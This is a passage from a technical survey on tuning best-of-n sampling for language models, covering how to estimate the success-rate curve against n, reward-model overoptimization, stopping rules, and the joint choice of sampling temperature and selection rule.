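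If a program can check the answers, it can check the whole pool. Labelling 64 responses to each of 500 prompts by hand would take 32,000 labels, which is impractical. People can instead label only the winners among the first 1, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 responses to each prompt, in the order the base model generated them. The same response often wins at several values of n, because an earlier winner survives each doubling of n half the time. A prompt has 3.75 different winners on average, so 500 prompts need about 1,900 labels. The estimates are noisier than with a fully labelled pool, because each n gets only one selection per prompt.

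A stronger reward model used as the grader can label far more responses, but it doesn't need to grade all of them. With a pool of 64, the best of 8 responses comes from the lower-scoring half in fewer than 3 of 1,000 selections, so someone interested only in n = 8 and above can leave that half ungraded.

### Computing the curve

For one prompt, sort the K responses from the lowest score to the highest, and let r_j be the true reward of the response at rank j. The estimate of true quality at n is then

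V̂(n) = Σ [ C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(K, n) ] × r_j, summed over j from n to K

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that the winner has rank j when one draws n different responses from the pool at random. For this to happen, the draw must include the response at rank j, and the other n − 1 must come from the j − 1 responses below it.

Suppose a prompt has five responses that, ranked from lowest to highest score, are wrong, wrong, right, right and wrong. For n = 2 there are ten possible pairs. The response at rank 3 has the higher score in two of them and the one at rank 4 in three, so the success rate is 50%. For n from 1 to 5, the formula gives 40%, 50%, 40%, 20% and 0%. Averaging the curves for all prompts gives the curve for the whole set.

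Gui and colleagues show that the estimate is unbiased for every n up to K. Simulation gives the same curve with some extra noise. Yano and colleagues simulated the curve using pools of 10,000 responses, drawing n responses 1,000 times and averaging the results. Both methods must sample without replacement. With replacement, a draw of 64 from a pool of 64 would miss the top-scoring response more than a third of the time, and the estimates for large n would move toward those for smaller n.

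Ties need care because they are common. In the public collection that Gui and colleagues analysed, the typical reward model gave at least two responses the same score on 73% of prompts. Replacing the true reward of each tied response with the average true reward of its tied group gives exactly the same result as breaking ties at random.

### A worked curve

Suppose the success rate at score quantile u is

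Q(u) = u − 0.5 × u²⁰

It rises almost in step with the quantile at first, reaches 84% near the 89th percentile, and falls to 50% at the very top. Since the winner's quantile has density n × uⁿ⁻¹, the two terms integrate to

V(n) = n/(n + 1) − 0.5 × n/(n + 20)

| n | Success rate | Percentage points below the best | Extra samples per additional right answer, compared with the row above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
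| 1 | 47.6% | 27.0 | |
| 2 | 62.1% | 12.5 | 7 |
| 4 | 71.7% | 2.9 | 21 |
| 5 | 73.3% | 1.3 | 60 |
| 6 | 74.2% | 0.4 | 119 |
| 8 | 74.6% | 0 | 468 |
| 10 | 74.2% | 0.4 | none gained |
| 16 | 71.9% | 2.7 | none gained |
| 32 | 66.2% | 8.4 | none gained |
| 64 | 60.4% | 14.2 | none gained |

The best n is 8, but every n from 5 to 14 performs within two percentage points of it, even though the number of samples differs almost threefold over that range. Best-of-6 uses a quarter fewer samples than best-of-8 and performs 0.4 points worse. Best-of-4 and best-of-16 are about equally far below the peak, but best-of-16 uses four times as many samples and moves the output distribution further from the base model. The smaller n is therefore the better choice when two values look equally good.

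Plotting Q, the average true reward at each score rank, is a quick way to check the result. Gui and colleagues show that a turning point in Q at quantile u affects the curve most near n = u/(1 − u). Here Q turns at the 89th percentile, so the effect is largest near n = 7.8.

### How certain is the peak?

A measured curve has random error, and its highest point is partly due to chance. The bootstrap estimates this error by drawing prompts at random, with replacement, to form many new data sets and computing the curve for each. Each drawn prompt must keep all its responses, because responses to the same prompt share its difficulty.

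An ordinary 95% interval for the drop after the peak would be too narrow, because the peak was chosen as the highest point. Gui and colleagues computed the drop from each n to the largest n in 2,000 artificial data sets, then widened all the intervals together so that in 95% of cases they held for every n at once. The resulting intervals extended 1.0 to 2.8 percentage points either side of the estimated drop with 500 mathematics problems, and 0.7 to 1.2 points with 1,319 easier ones. These margins are smaller than the 4 points for a single success rate, because both success rates in each drop come from the same prompts. A one-point drop would usually still go undetected with 500 prompts.

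The location of a flat peak is even less certain. For one reward model in the same experiment, Gui and colleagues calculated an exact best n of 68, but their estimates from smoothed versions of Q ranged from 6 to 45, depending on the smoothing. For the same reward model in the input format that made accuracy clearly fall, the exact best n was 3 and every smoothed estimate was 3 or 4. A precise best n is therefore only meaningful if the curve has a clear peak.

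One rule is to choose the smallest n whose measured quality is within error of the best. In the worked example, 500 prompts were probably too few to distinguish best-of-5 from best-of-8, so the rule might pick 5 and save three samples per prompt. With very few prompts, however, every n is within error of the best, and the rule would pick a value that is much too small. It is safer to decide beforehand how much quality to give up, say one point, and collect enough prompts to measure a difference of that size.

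The success rate at the chosen n should be measured on prompts that were not used to choose it. One can choose n on half of the prompts, measure the success rate on the other half, and swap the halves. If the two halves give n = 5 and n = 12, the curve is probably flat between them and 5 is good enough.

### Errors in the stronger grader

Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a language model or a more expensive reward model as the source of true rewards when nothing better is available. The effect of its errors depends on whether the error rate varies with the score used for selection. Suppose it misjudges 10% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones at every score. The measured success rate is then 0.1 + 0.8 × V(n). In the worked example, the measured fall between n = 8 and n = 64 is 11 points instead of 14, but the peak stays at n = 8.

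Errors that the grader shares with the reward model move the peak of the measured curve. In the worked curve, the term 0.5 × u²⁰ represents wrong answers that get very high scores, perhaps because they are long and confident. If the grader marks half of these answers correct, the measured curve is n/(n + 1) − 0.25 × n/(n + 20), which peaks at n = 14 with an apparent success rate of 83%, though the actual rate there is 73%. If it marks 80% of them correct, the measured peak moves to n = 45, where the actual rate is only 63%. If it marks all of them correct, the measured curve never falls.

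More prompts do not help detect whether the grader shares the reward model's faults, but a few human labels can. An operator can show people the winning responses at the chosen n and at a much smaller n for the same prompts, without saying which is which. If the grader scores the winners at the chosen n higher but people see no improvement, the grader probably shares the reward model's faults.

### No inference beyond the pool

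With a pool of eight responses per prompt, the curve in the worked example would rise up to n = 8. Someone who extended the trend to n = 16 would expect a further gain but lose 2.7 points. Gui and colleagues prove that no finite pool can rule out a later fall, so they advise against extrapolating a rising curve.

When answers can be checked, a larger pool can at least help show whether increasing n will stop helping. One suggested check is to plot the share of wrong answers that score above each value, on a logarithmic scale. If the errors are independent of the true reward, a line that drops ever more steeply indicates that larger n will keep helping, a straight line means that the gains will level off, and a line that flattens out means that they will eventually disappear. A line for right answers is also useful. If it drops faster than the line for wrong answers, wrong answers will dominate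 the highest scores at some n, even if the pool is too small to show it. The plot needs many responses with extreme scores, and Gui and colleagues did not attempt it with 32 responses per prompt.

A measured n also applies only to the base model that produced the pool. On code, one reward model's four top-scored responses out of 32 were correct 13.0 points more often than average when Llama 3 8B wrote the responses, but 12.7 points less often than average when Claude 3 Haiku wrote them.

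### Solving for n with HedgeTune

HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, finds the best n by solving an equation instead of comparing points on the curve. It needs a set of responses with both a reward-model score and a true reward, but not the base model's probabilities. It works as follows:

1. Convert each reward-model score to its score quantile u among the responses to the same prompt.
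2. For a trial value of n, multiply each response's true reward by (1/n + ln u) × n × uⁿ⁻¹ and add up the results. The sum estimates the slope of the true-quality curve at n.
3. Find the n at which the sum is zero, for example by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.
4. Round to a whole number.

This solves the equation for the best n given earlier, which for the worked curve becomes

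1/(n + 1)² = 10/(n + 20)²

with the solution n = 7.8, which rounds to 8. Small errors in the data matter little here. If the coefficient 0.5 in Q came out as 0.4 or 0.6, the solution would be 9.4 or 6.7, and the resulting n would still be within 0.2 points of the best.

Khalaf and colleagues tested HedgeTune on 60,000 responses to a single prompt. They set the true reward equal to the reward-model score, except among the top-scored responses, where they made it fall as the score rose. HedgeTune found the peaks in true reward. It needs only one calibration, after which n stays fixed.

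HedgeTune saves little when the pool is complete, because computing V̂(n) for every n takes seconds and also shows how flat the peak is. It returns a single number without an interval, and it does not account for the compute used for sampling. Its solution can be a trough instead of a peak, and there is no solution if quality rises over the whole measured range. The equation also does not limit n to the pool size, so a solution of n = 100 from 32 responses per prompt is an extrapolation. The method is more useful for selection rules with a continuous setting, which would otherwise require trying many values.

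### Capping n after an audit of the top scores

A simpler test checks only whether the highest-scoring responses are better than average. Gui and colleagues turned this test into a procedure for setting n. They evaluated the procedure on the public collection with 32 responses per prompt, which has about 500 prompts for each task and yields 65 combinations of task and reward model.

For each combination, they split the prompts into two halves. On one half, they compared the success rate of the four highest-scoring responses with that of all 32. If the top four were worse, they capped n at whichever of 1, 2, 4, 8, 12, 16, 24 and 32 did best on that half. Otherwise they kept n = 32. They measured the result on the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the procedure.

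Compared with always using n = 32, the cap raised the success rate by an average of 0.85 percentage points (95% interval 0.2 to 1.7). Nearly all of this came from six combinations with bad top scores, all on code, where the average gain was 9.2 points.

| Reward model, on code | Pairwise accuracy | Best n up to 32 | Gain from the cap on held-out prompts, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eurus, 7 billion parameters | 53.7% | 2 | 5.9 |
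| Skywork, 8 billion | 51.4% | 2 | 3.9 |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 47.7% | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2, 1.8 billion | 46.4% | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2, 7 billion | 45.2% | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling, 7 billion | 38.7% | 1 | 16.5 |

For four of the six reward models, the best n was 1, so the right decision was to stop using them for code. These four included the largest reward model in the collection.

Pairwise accuracy predicted where the cap would help almost as well as the top-score audit did. The cap produced a clear gain on held-out prompts in 9 of the 130 halves. Given a random pair of halves, one from these nine and one from the rest, the audit assigned the higher risk to the right one 98.3% of the time and low pairwise accuracy did so 97.2% of the time, a difference well within the margin of error. None of the six bad reward models ranked more than 54% of pairs correctly. The test therefore did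 not include a reward model that was accurate overall but bad at the top, which the audit can in principle detect and pairwise accuracy cannot. The shape of the scores alone, without any true rewards, did worse than chance on the same measure, at 35.5%.

The audit can also miss a large drop in success rate. In the worked curve, responses in the top eighth of scores have a success rate of 76%, which is 28 points above the average response. Someone relying on the audit would therefore keep n at 32, where the success rate is 8.4 points below its peak. The audit detects reward models whose top-scoring responses are worse than a random response, while the full curve also detects those whose top-scoring responses are only worse than the ones scored just below them. With true rewards for the whole pool, one can compute both without more data. The audit is most useful for screening many reward models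 with small pools.

When the audit finds a problem, the top-scored wrong responses are usually worth reading. In the code tasks, Gui and colleagues found that these responses were more polished than other wrong programs. They were about 13% longer and more likely to define the requested function and describe it, but less likely to contain examples or tests.

### Choosing n for each prompt without labels

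A single n is too large for some prompts and too small for others. Yano and colleagues propose a rule that decides when to stop sampling for each prompt, without needing true rewards. After each new response, the rule fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores so far. It treats the group with the higher mean as right answers and the other as wrong ones. If the lower group has the larger spread, the rule uses the earlier formula to compute the crossover n*, the number of samples at which the best wrong answer's score catches up with the best right answer's. It stops once it has drawn that many samples, but never before 32, because the approximation behind the formula is unreliable for small n. It then returns the highest-scoring response.

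The rule depends on right answers scoring higher on average than wrong ones, which was true for 89% of the problems studied. Stopping early does harm when right answers have the lower mean but the larger spread, because quality would recover at larger n. This happened on 1.4% of problems, while 71% had the pattern the rule is meant to catch. Requiring the two means to differ by at least one score unit lowered these shares to 0.4% and 57%. The size of a score unit differs between reward models, so this threshold needs adjusting for each one.

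Yano and colleagues tested the rule on mathematics and programming problems with several reward models. The rule saved 21% to 32% of the samples for four of them with a planned n of 8,192. The success rate rose by 0.7 points with one of these reward models and changed by less than 0.1 points with the other three. The rule saved 5% to 9% with a planned n of 64.

On problems where a larger n lowered the success rate, the rule recovered only part of the loss. With one reward model, the success rate on these problems was about 16% up to n = 512 and 4.9% at n = 8,192. With early stopping it was 8.6%. One likely reason is that n* comes well after the success rate peaks, as calculated earlier. The rule also takes at least 32 samples, so it can't stop in time on prompts whose success rate peaks earlier. It can therefore save compute at very large n, but it doesn't help choose between n = 4 and n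 = 16.

### Stopping when another sample is not worth its cost

Other rules stop when the expected improvement in the score no longer justifies another sample. Suppose the best response so far has score quantile v. A new response beats it with probability 1 − v, and by (1 − v)/2 on average when it does, so the expected improvement in quantile is (1 − v)²/2. If c is the smallest expected improvement that justifies another sample, the rule stops once v exceeds 1 − √(2c).

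With c = 0.005, the rule stops at the first response above the 90th percentile. This takes 10 samples on average, and the winner's average quantile is 0.95. The best fixed n for the same c is 13, with an average quantile of 0.93. Sampling one response at a time gives a better score with fewer samples, but the user waits for about ten generations in a row.

Jacobson and colleagues limit the waiting to two batches. The system generates and scores a first batch and records how long it took. It then draws a second batch only if the expected improvement exceeds the cost of the extra samples plus the cost of the delay. With N new responses, the expected improvement is

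(1 − v) − (1 − vᴺ⁺¹)/(N + 1)

Four more responses raise the best response's quantile by 0.066 on average if the best of the first batch is at the 80th percentile, but by only 0.005 if it is at the 95th. One of their settings applies a penalty of about 0.0003 per response and about 0.03 per second of waiting. At the 80th percentile, a second batch is then worthwhile if it takes one second, for a total penalty of 0.033, but not if it takes three seconds, for a total penalty of 0.096.

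The rule uses the first batch's time to predict the second's, so it stops earlier on a busy server without measuring the load. A regression fitted to other prompts estimates v from the first batch's scores. Because the rule uses score quantiles, the same penalties for samples and delay work across different prompts and reward models. In simulations by Jacobson and colleagues, the rule matched the score of ordinary best-of-n with a lower combined penalty for samples and delay. Taking delay into account helped most when response times varied a lot. They have not tested the rule on a live service.

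Several earlier rules differ in how they predict the gain from more samples. BEACON assumes that scores are normally distributed and updates its estimate of the distribution with each response. LAND learns a set of typical score distributions from other prompts. AdaBoN draws a small first batch for each of many prompts, then divides a fixed number of samples among them. This suits offline work, but for a single request it always uses the full budget and takes twice as long as ordinary best-of-n.

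All these rules count a higher score as an improvement, whether or not the response is better. Yano and colleagues compared their rule with five versions of a cost-based rule by Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, at equal numbers of samples. Up to about 64 samples per problem, the success rates were within half a percentage point of each other. At 1,024 samples, their rule's success rate was 33.9%, while the cost-based versions that could use that many reached 31.5% to 32.2%.

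On the worked curve, a rule that stops at the first response above the 90th percentile would have a success rate of 74%, nearly as high as best-of-8's. If each sample cost a quarter as much, the rule's threshold would rise to the 95th percentile. The winner's average quantile would then rise from 0.95 to 0.975, but the success rate would fall to 66%. An operator can avoid this by measuring the average curve first and using its best n as the maximum number of samples for any prompt, even if the stopping rule would continue sampling.

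## Setting the sampling temperature together with n

Changing the temperature changes the base model and therefore the curve of true reward against n, so the best n and the best temperature depend on each other.

The network gives each possible next token a number, and the sampler divides these numbers by the temperature T before converting them into probabilities. This is equivalent to raising each token's probability at T = 1 to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they add up to 1. Suppose the model gives one token 80% and another 20% at T = 1. At T = 0.5 the split is 94% to 6%, and at T = 2 it is 67% to 33%. If a response contains ten such choices, the sampler picks the likelier token every time in 55% of responses at T = 0.5, 11% at T = 1 and 2% at T = 2.

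A higher temperature usually makes the responses to a prompt vary more in quality and lowers their average quality. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (Du, Yang and Welleck, 2025) explains the lower average with a simple simulation in which one unsuitable token makes the next more likely to be unsuitable. The model mostly explores other good continuations up to a certain temperature, beyond which errors build on each other and quality drops quickly.

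A higher temperature does not always widen the spread of candidates usefully. *MOSAIC* (2026) describes a system that generates programs for managing a processor's cache and measures their hit rates. In one test, gpt-oss-20b wrote 100 programs at each of four temperatures. At T = 0.7, more than 60 of them beat an established method. At T = 1.0, at most ten had a hit rate above zero, partly because many did not compile, so best-of-100 was effectively a choice among ten or fewer programs.

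### How many different responses are in the pool?

At low temperatures, many of the n responses are copies or near-copies. *CarBoN* (2025) compares this to buying 100 lottery tickets with the same number. If the base model can give only five responses to a prompt, all equally likely, 16 draws include 4.9 of them on average. Best-of-64 then does no better than picking the best of the five. If rewards are normally distributed, that response averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.34 for the best of 64 different responses.

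*Effective n* is the number of clearly different candidates among the n draws. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) reports that 30% to 40% of the solutions in a sample of 128 repeated earlier ones, which leaves 77 to 90 different solutions. If each of these counts as one independent draw, m(n) falls from 2.59 to between 2.41 and 2.47, so the repeats use 30% to 40% of the compute but reduce the gain by only 5% to 7%.

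Responses can also repeat each other in different words. In *More Than Mimicking Reviewers* (2026), a language model proposed 5,120 criticisms of research papers. 1,265 matched a problem on the target list, but only 656 of them were distinct in meaning. A second method rejected near-copies and asked for replacements, and it raised the number of problems found from 80 to 140 out of 178. It used five times as many tokens, and a smaller share of its criticisms matched a problem.

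Raising the temperature reduces repetition only up to a point. In *Generating Diverse Hypotheses for Inductive Reasoning* (2024), GPT-4o-mini wrote more distinct programs as the temperature rose to 1.33, but not clearly more at 1.67. Accuracy stopped improving at 1.0.

A curve computed from a stored pool already includes the effect of repeats, so it needs no correction. Effective n mainly helps explain why such a curve flattens early.

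### Why the best temperature rises with n

In the normal-error model, the winner's expected true reward at temperature T is

average(T) + correlation(T) × spread(T) × m(n)

The average and the spread (standard deviation) describe the true rewards of the base model's responses to one prompt. The correlation is between reward-model score and true reward across those responses, and m(n) is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws.

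Suppose a cool setting has an average of 0 and a spread of 0.6, a warm one has an average of −0.5 and a spread of 1.0, and the correlation is 0.7 in both. The cool setting then gives 0.42 × m(n) and the warm one gives −0.5 + 0.7 × m(n). These are equal at m(n) = 0.5/0.28 = 1.79, so the cool setting is better up to n = 16 and the warm one is better from n = 17.

| n | Cool, correlation 0.7 | Warm, correlation 0.7 | Warm, correlation 0.6 |
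| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 1.14 | 0.91 |
| 256 | 1.19 | 1.48 | 1.20 |

The average does not depend on n, but the gain from correlation × spread grows with m(n). If correlation × spread increases with temperature, the best temperature stays the same or rises as n grows.

The n at which the warm setting overtakes the cool one depends strongly on the reward model. If the reward model's correlation with true reward on warm samples is 0.6 instead of 0.7, the warm setting overtakes only at about n = 220. If the correlation is 0.42 or below, it never does. If the reward model is perfect at both temperatures, it does so at n = 6.

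The switch point also depends strongly on the averages. With the correlation back at 0.7, a warm average of −0.4 lowers the switch point from n = 17 to n = 9, and an average of −0.6 raises it to about n = 39. Estimates of the three quantities from a small pool can therefore locate the switch point only roughly.

### Tuning the temperature on the reward-model score

Choosing the temperature by reward-model score favours high temperatures more than choosing it by true reward. The score's standard deviation is the true reward's standard deviation divided by the correlation between them, so a less reliable reward model produces higher top scores. In the example, the correlation is 0.7 at the cooler setting and 0.6 at the warm one, and the scores have standard deviations of 0.86 and 1.67. The warm setting has the higher reward-model score from n = 3, but the higher true reward only from about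 n = 220.

The report on Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) includes an early published comparison of temperatures for best-of-n. It plots the highest reward-model score among 1 to 100 responses at several temperatures. For the chat model trained with reinforcement learning, scores with 10 to 100 responses were highest at temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3. The highest-scoring temperature changed as training continued, so Meta had to keep readjusting it. The comparison used only reward-model scores, not true rewards, so it cannot show which temperature produces the best responses.

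### Experiments with a perfect check

With a perfect check, such as a program that verifies answers, the best temperature for a single prompt does not depend on n. The success rate, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, is highest at whichever temperature gives the highest p, the chance that one answer is right. This differs from the formula above because the average and spread of right-or-wrong scores both depend only on p, so there is no trade-off between them.

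*When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* (Jeong, 2026) instead attributes the rise to differences between prompts. As n grows, easy prompts get solved at almost any temperature, so the result depends more on the hard ones. If a higher temperature helps on hard prompts and hurts on easy ones, the best temperature rises with n.

Suppose half the prompts are easy, with p = 0.60 − 0.30T, and half are hard, with p = 0.25 + 0.15T. The best temperature is 0 for n = 1 and n = 2, 0.32 for n = 3, and 0.67 for n = 10, and it approaches 0.78 as n grows. At n = 10, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.67 increases the success rate from 97.2% to 99.0%.

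Jeong also constructs a case in which the best temperature falls from 1 at n = 1 towards 0.42 at large n. In that case the response to temperature is much steeper, and only a fifth of the prompts do worse when the temperature rises. In real experiments, the best temperature usually rises with n. For OpenAI's Codex, an early code model, it was about 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for 100.

Du and colleagues measured the best temperature for 13 models on 100 short programming problems, checking the answers with unit tests. At n = 128, a temperature of 0.9 gave accuracy within two percentage points of the best for 12 of the 13 models.

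| Fixed temperature | Average accuracy lost against each model's best temperature, in points |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 22.5 |
| 0.3 | 10.7 |
| 0.5 | 5.1 |
| 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1.1 | 4.2 |

Setting the temperature too low therefore hurt performance much more than setting it slightly too high, at least with a perfect check and a large n. On mathematics problems, where Du and colleagues took the most common answer instead of checking each one, 0.7 was the best fixed temperature. The best temperature range changed little beyond n = 32.

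Not every test supports a temperature of 0.9. *S* (2025), which also deals with code, found that temperatures between 0.2 and 0.7 helped, while 0.95 did not help and made some models worse.

#### Choosing a temperature without labels

Du and colleagues propose a way to choose the temperature without known correct answers. The method generates responses at temperatures 0.1 apart and measures the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. As temperature increases, entropy rises slowly, then sharply as the text becomes incoherent. The method picks the temperature at which the curve of log entropy starts to bend upwards, and adds 0.1 for best-of-n.

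On the programming problems, the method scored 0.5 points lower on average than each model's best temperature, while the best fixed temperature scored 0.9 points lower. In a test with one model, about 40 responses per temperature were enough. The method adds 0.1 to the temperature because one right answer is enough when a perfect check can find it. With a learned reward model, the method is likely to suggest too high a temperature, because it measures how the text deteriorates but not selection errors.

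### Experiments with a learned reward model

The clearest comparison of selection by a perfect check and by a learned reward model is in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024). The paper varied n and temperature together for Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters solving competition mathematics problems. With the perfect check, the best temperature rose with n. With the learned reward model, lower temperatures were generally more accurate. Accuracy tended to fall as n grew, faster at higher temperatures, and kept improving with n only at very low temperatures.

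In their results for the smaller model at T = 1, a single response was right 22% of the time, and best-of-32 with the learned reward model was right 26.8% of the time. At least one of the 32 responses was right on 60.0% of problems, so selection achieved only about an eighth of the improvement a perfect reward model would have given.

This reward model was trained on responses from a different, larger model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which probably made it less reliable on Gemma's responses. Overoptimization was weaker when Chow and colleagues used the 9-billion-parameter models. That fits the formula, but they enlarged both the base model and the reward model, so the result does not show which of the two made the difference.

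*Fixing the Broken Compass* (2025) attributes the falling accuracy to the reward model's trouble telling rare wrong answers from right ones. At higher temperatures the base model wrote more varied wrong answers, many of them rare. In the formula, this is a correlation that falls as temperature rises.

The fall does not happen in every case. *Predicting Inference-Time Scaling Gains from Labeled Validation-Set Output Statistics* (2026) found that for some models, few answers agreed at T = 0.7 and 1.0, yet the reward model could still pick out a rare correct one. *Test-Time Scaling with Diffusion Language Models via Reward-Guided Stitching* (2026) also found that moderate to high temperatures worked best, with the exact value depending on the problem set. Unlike ordinary best-of-n, which selects a whole response, its method scores single reasoning steps with a reward model and combines good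 steps from different responses, so a response with one good step can still be useful.

### Mixing temperatures in one pool

An operator can also draw some candidates at a low temperature and some at a high one. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) drew 1,024 answers at each temperature from 0.0 to 1.2 and compared the whole collection with 1,024 answers at T = 0.6. The mixture has an advantage in this comparison because it contains many more answers.

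*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) compared sampling all n answers at one temperature with spreading them over several. The study tested four models on code, mathematics and reasoning about other people's beliefs, sampling about 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures and checking them automatically. The best possible mixture of temperatures beat any single temperature used for all n by about 10% at some values of n, but tuning a single temperature for each n removed most of this advantage. An even spread over all temperatures did somewhat worse than a well-tuned single one, but is reasonable for someone who cannot tune.

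Mixing temperatures gains little because each prompt gets fewer samples at its best temperature. Suppose two prompts need different temperatures and the samples are split evenly between the two. Half of each prompt's samples are then mostly wasted. When success rates are low, splitting beats a single compromise temperature only if the compromise has less than half the success rate of each prompt's best temperature. Orly and colleagues found that many questions of similar difficulty share a temperature with at least half of each question's best success rate.

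They also found that the best temperature for a given n depends mainly on prompts that take roughly n attempts to solve. By their formula, at n = 16 these are prompts the base model gets right about 1% to 18% of the time. Changing the share of much easier or much harder prompts therefore has little effect on the best temperature. When they chose the temperature using randomly distorted mixes of difficulty, performance on the original mix usually fell by less than 10%.

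With a learned reward model, mixing temperatures can also favor worse candidates. In the earlier example with correlations of 0.7 and 0.6, suppose the pool has eight cool and eight warm candidates. The top warm score averages 1.87 and the top cool score 1.22, so the winner is usually warm. But the true reward of the top-scored warm candidate averages 0.35, against 0.60 for the cool one. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) mixes candidates at T = 0.2 and T = 0.8, but only to illustrate its reward model. Before mixing, an operator should check that the warm candidates that win are really better than the cool ones.

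### Top-p and min-p

Some samplers drop unlikely tokens before drawing one, which limits the damage from a high temperature. Top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share, such as 95%. Min-p drops every token whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the most likely token's, so it keeps fewer tokens when most of the probability is on one token.

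*Turning Up the Heat* (2024), which introduced min-p, reports that it gives better quality and diversity than top-p, especially at high temperatures. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) disputes this, citing a new study with human judges. In that study, min-p did better only in settings where all the samplers scored lower than they did in other settings, such as T = 1. The advantage therefore has little practical value for someone who wants the best quality or diversity.

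Neither comparison tested best-of-n. Min-p may still make a warm setting less risky, but so far there is no good reason to expect it to beat a well-chosen temperature. Changing either cutoff, like changing the temperature, changes the base model and requires a new pool.

### KL divergence when the temperature changes

The formula ln n − (n − 1)/n measures the distance from the base model at the temperature that generated the candidates. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) makes a related point about evaluation: the error rate measured at T = 0.8 belongs to the model at T = 0.8, not to the original one. If the reference is the model at T = 1, the temperature change adds a term:

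KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n + average over winners of ln( p_T(y|x) / p₁(y|x) )

Here p_T and p₁ are the probabilities of the winning response at temperature T and at temperature 1. One pass of the model over each winner gives its token probabilities at both temperatures, so no new generation is necessary.

The average must run over the winners, because selection can increase or reverse the effect of the temperature. Suppose the model's whole response is one token, A with 20% probability or B with 80%. At T = 2 the probabilities are 33% and 67%, which is 0.05 nats from the original. With best-of-2 at T = 2 and a reward model that prefers A, selection adds 0.10 nats and the temperature term 0.20, for a total of 0.31. If the reward model prefers B, the two parts are 0.13 and −0.11. The total is only 0.03, because selection has nearly undone the temperature change. (With only two responses, the exact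 selection part is smaller than the formula gives.)

Best-of-n makes a response at most n times as likely, but this limit is also relative to the response's probability at the chosen temperature. In the example, best-of-2 returns A 56% of the time, which is 2.8 times its original probability.

For long responses, the temperature term can be much larger than the selection term. Near T = 1, a change of temperature alone adds roughly

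½ × (1/T − 1)² × V

nats per token, where V is the variance of the log-probability of the next token. If V averages 0.5, lowering the temperature to 0.8 adds about 6 nats over 400 tokens, as much as best-of-1,000. An operator who normally serves the model at T = 0.8 should use that as the reference, since users already receive its output.

### Choosing the pair

With a learned reward model and n between 4 and 16, a good first guess is the temperature that gives the best single responses. With so few samples, the extra spread from a higher temperature has little chance to make up for the lower average quality. Chow and colleagues found that lower temperatures also work better at larger n when the reward model is unreliable. With a perfect checker and n above 32, temperatures of 0.7 to 0.9 are a better starting point.

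One can test the guess by building pools for the same prompts at three or four temperatures and computing the curve of true reward against n for each. With 500 prompts, 64 responses per prompt and four temperatures, this takes 128,000 responses. A smaller first round with 16 responses per prompt can eliminate the clearly worse temperatures. If only some responses can be given true rewards, they should be the top-scored ones at each remaining temperature, because the errors caused by a high temperature appear there.

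Trying four temperatures and seven values of n gives 28 combinations, so measuring the best one on held-out prompts matters even more than when choosing n alone. If two temperatures perform equally well at the chosen n, the lower one is safer because its result depends less on the reward model.

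## Changing the selection rule instead of lowering n

Suppose an operator has generated and scored 64 candidates per prompt, then finds that measured true reward peaks at n = 8. The simplest remedy is to pick 8 of the 64 at random and return the one with the highest reward-model score. On the worked curve from the section on measurement, Q(u) = u − 0.5 × u²⁰, this raises the success rate from 60.4% to 74.6%, but it leaves 56 candidates unused. Other rules use all 64 and limit how often they return the top-scored response.

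The table shows the results of several such rules on the worked curve, each at about its best setting. The last column shows what the success rate would be if the reward model had no fault at the top, so that Q(u) = u.

| Rule, with 64 candidates | Success rate on the worked curve | Success rate without the fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best-of-64 | 60.4% | 98.5% |
| Best of 8 random candidates | 74.6% | 88.9% |
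| Soft best-of-n on ranks, λ = 10 | 73.9% | 89.4% |
| Best-of-Poisson, 9 samples on average | 73.9% | 89.1% |
| Pessimistic selection on ranks, β = 0.05 | 76.3% | 88.7% |
| Random choice among the top 13 | 77.7% | 89.2% |
| Always the eighth-highest score | 82.6% | 87.7% |

Apart from best-of-64, the rules are almost equally selective, so the last column barely varies. They differ in how often they return a response from the very top of the scores, where the reward model is faulty. None can exceed 84%, the highest point of Q, because they only change how often they select each score rank. Going higher requires better scores, which caution and reward-model ensembles are meant to provide.

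### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n picks the winner at random and gives candidate i, with reward-model score rᵢ, the chance

e^(λrᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(λrⱼ)

where the sum runs over all n candidates. With scores of 1, 2 and 3, λ = 1 gives chances of 9%, 24% and 67%, and λ = 3 gives 0.2%, 5% and 95%. At λ = 0 the choice is completely random, so the result is the same as a single draw from the base model. As λ grows, the rule turns into ordinary best-of-n. If λ stays fixed and n grows, the rule approaches a distribution that multiplies each response's base probability by e^(λr) and rescales. That is the distribution with the highest average score for its KL divergence.

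The right λ depends on the units of the scores, so a value tuned for one reward model doesn't carry over to another. Raw scores also weaken the protection. If a fourth candidate in the example mistakenly gets a score of 12, it is selected 99.98% of the time at λ = 1. Aminian and colleagues avoid both problems by converting scores to quantiles, using 256 sampled responses per prompt. An operator with a smaller pool can use each candidate's rank divided by n.

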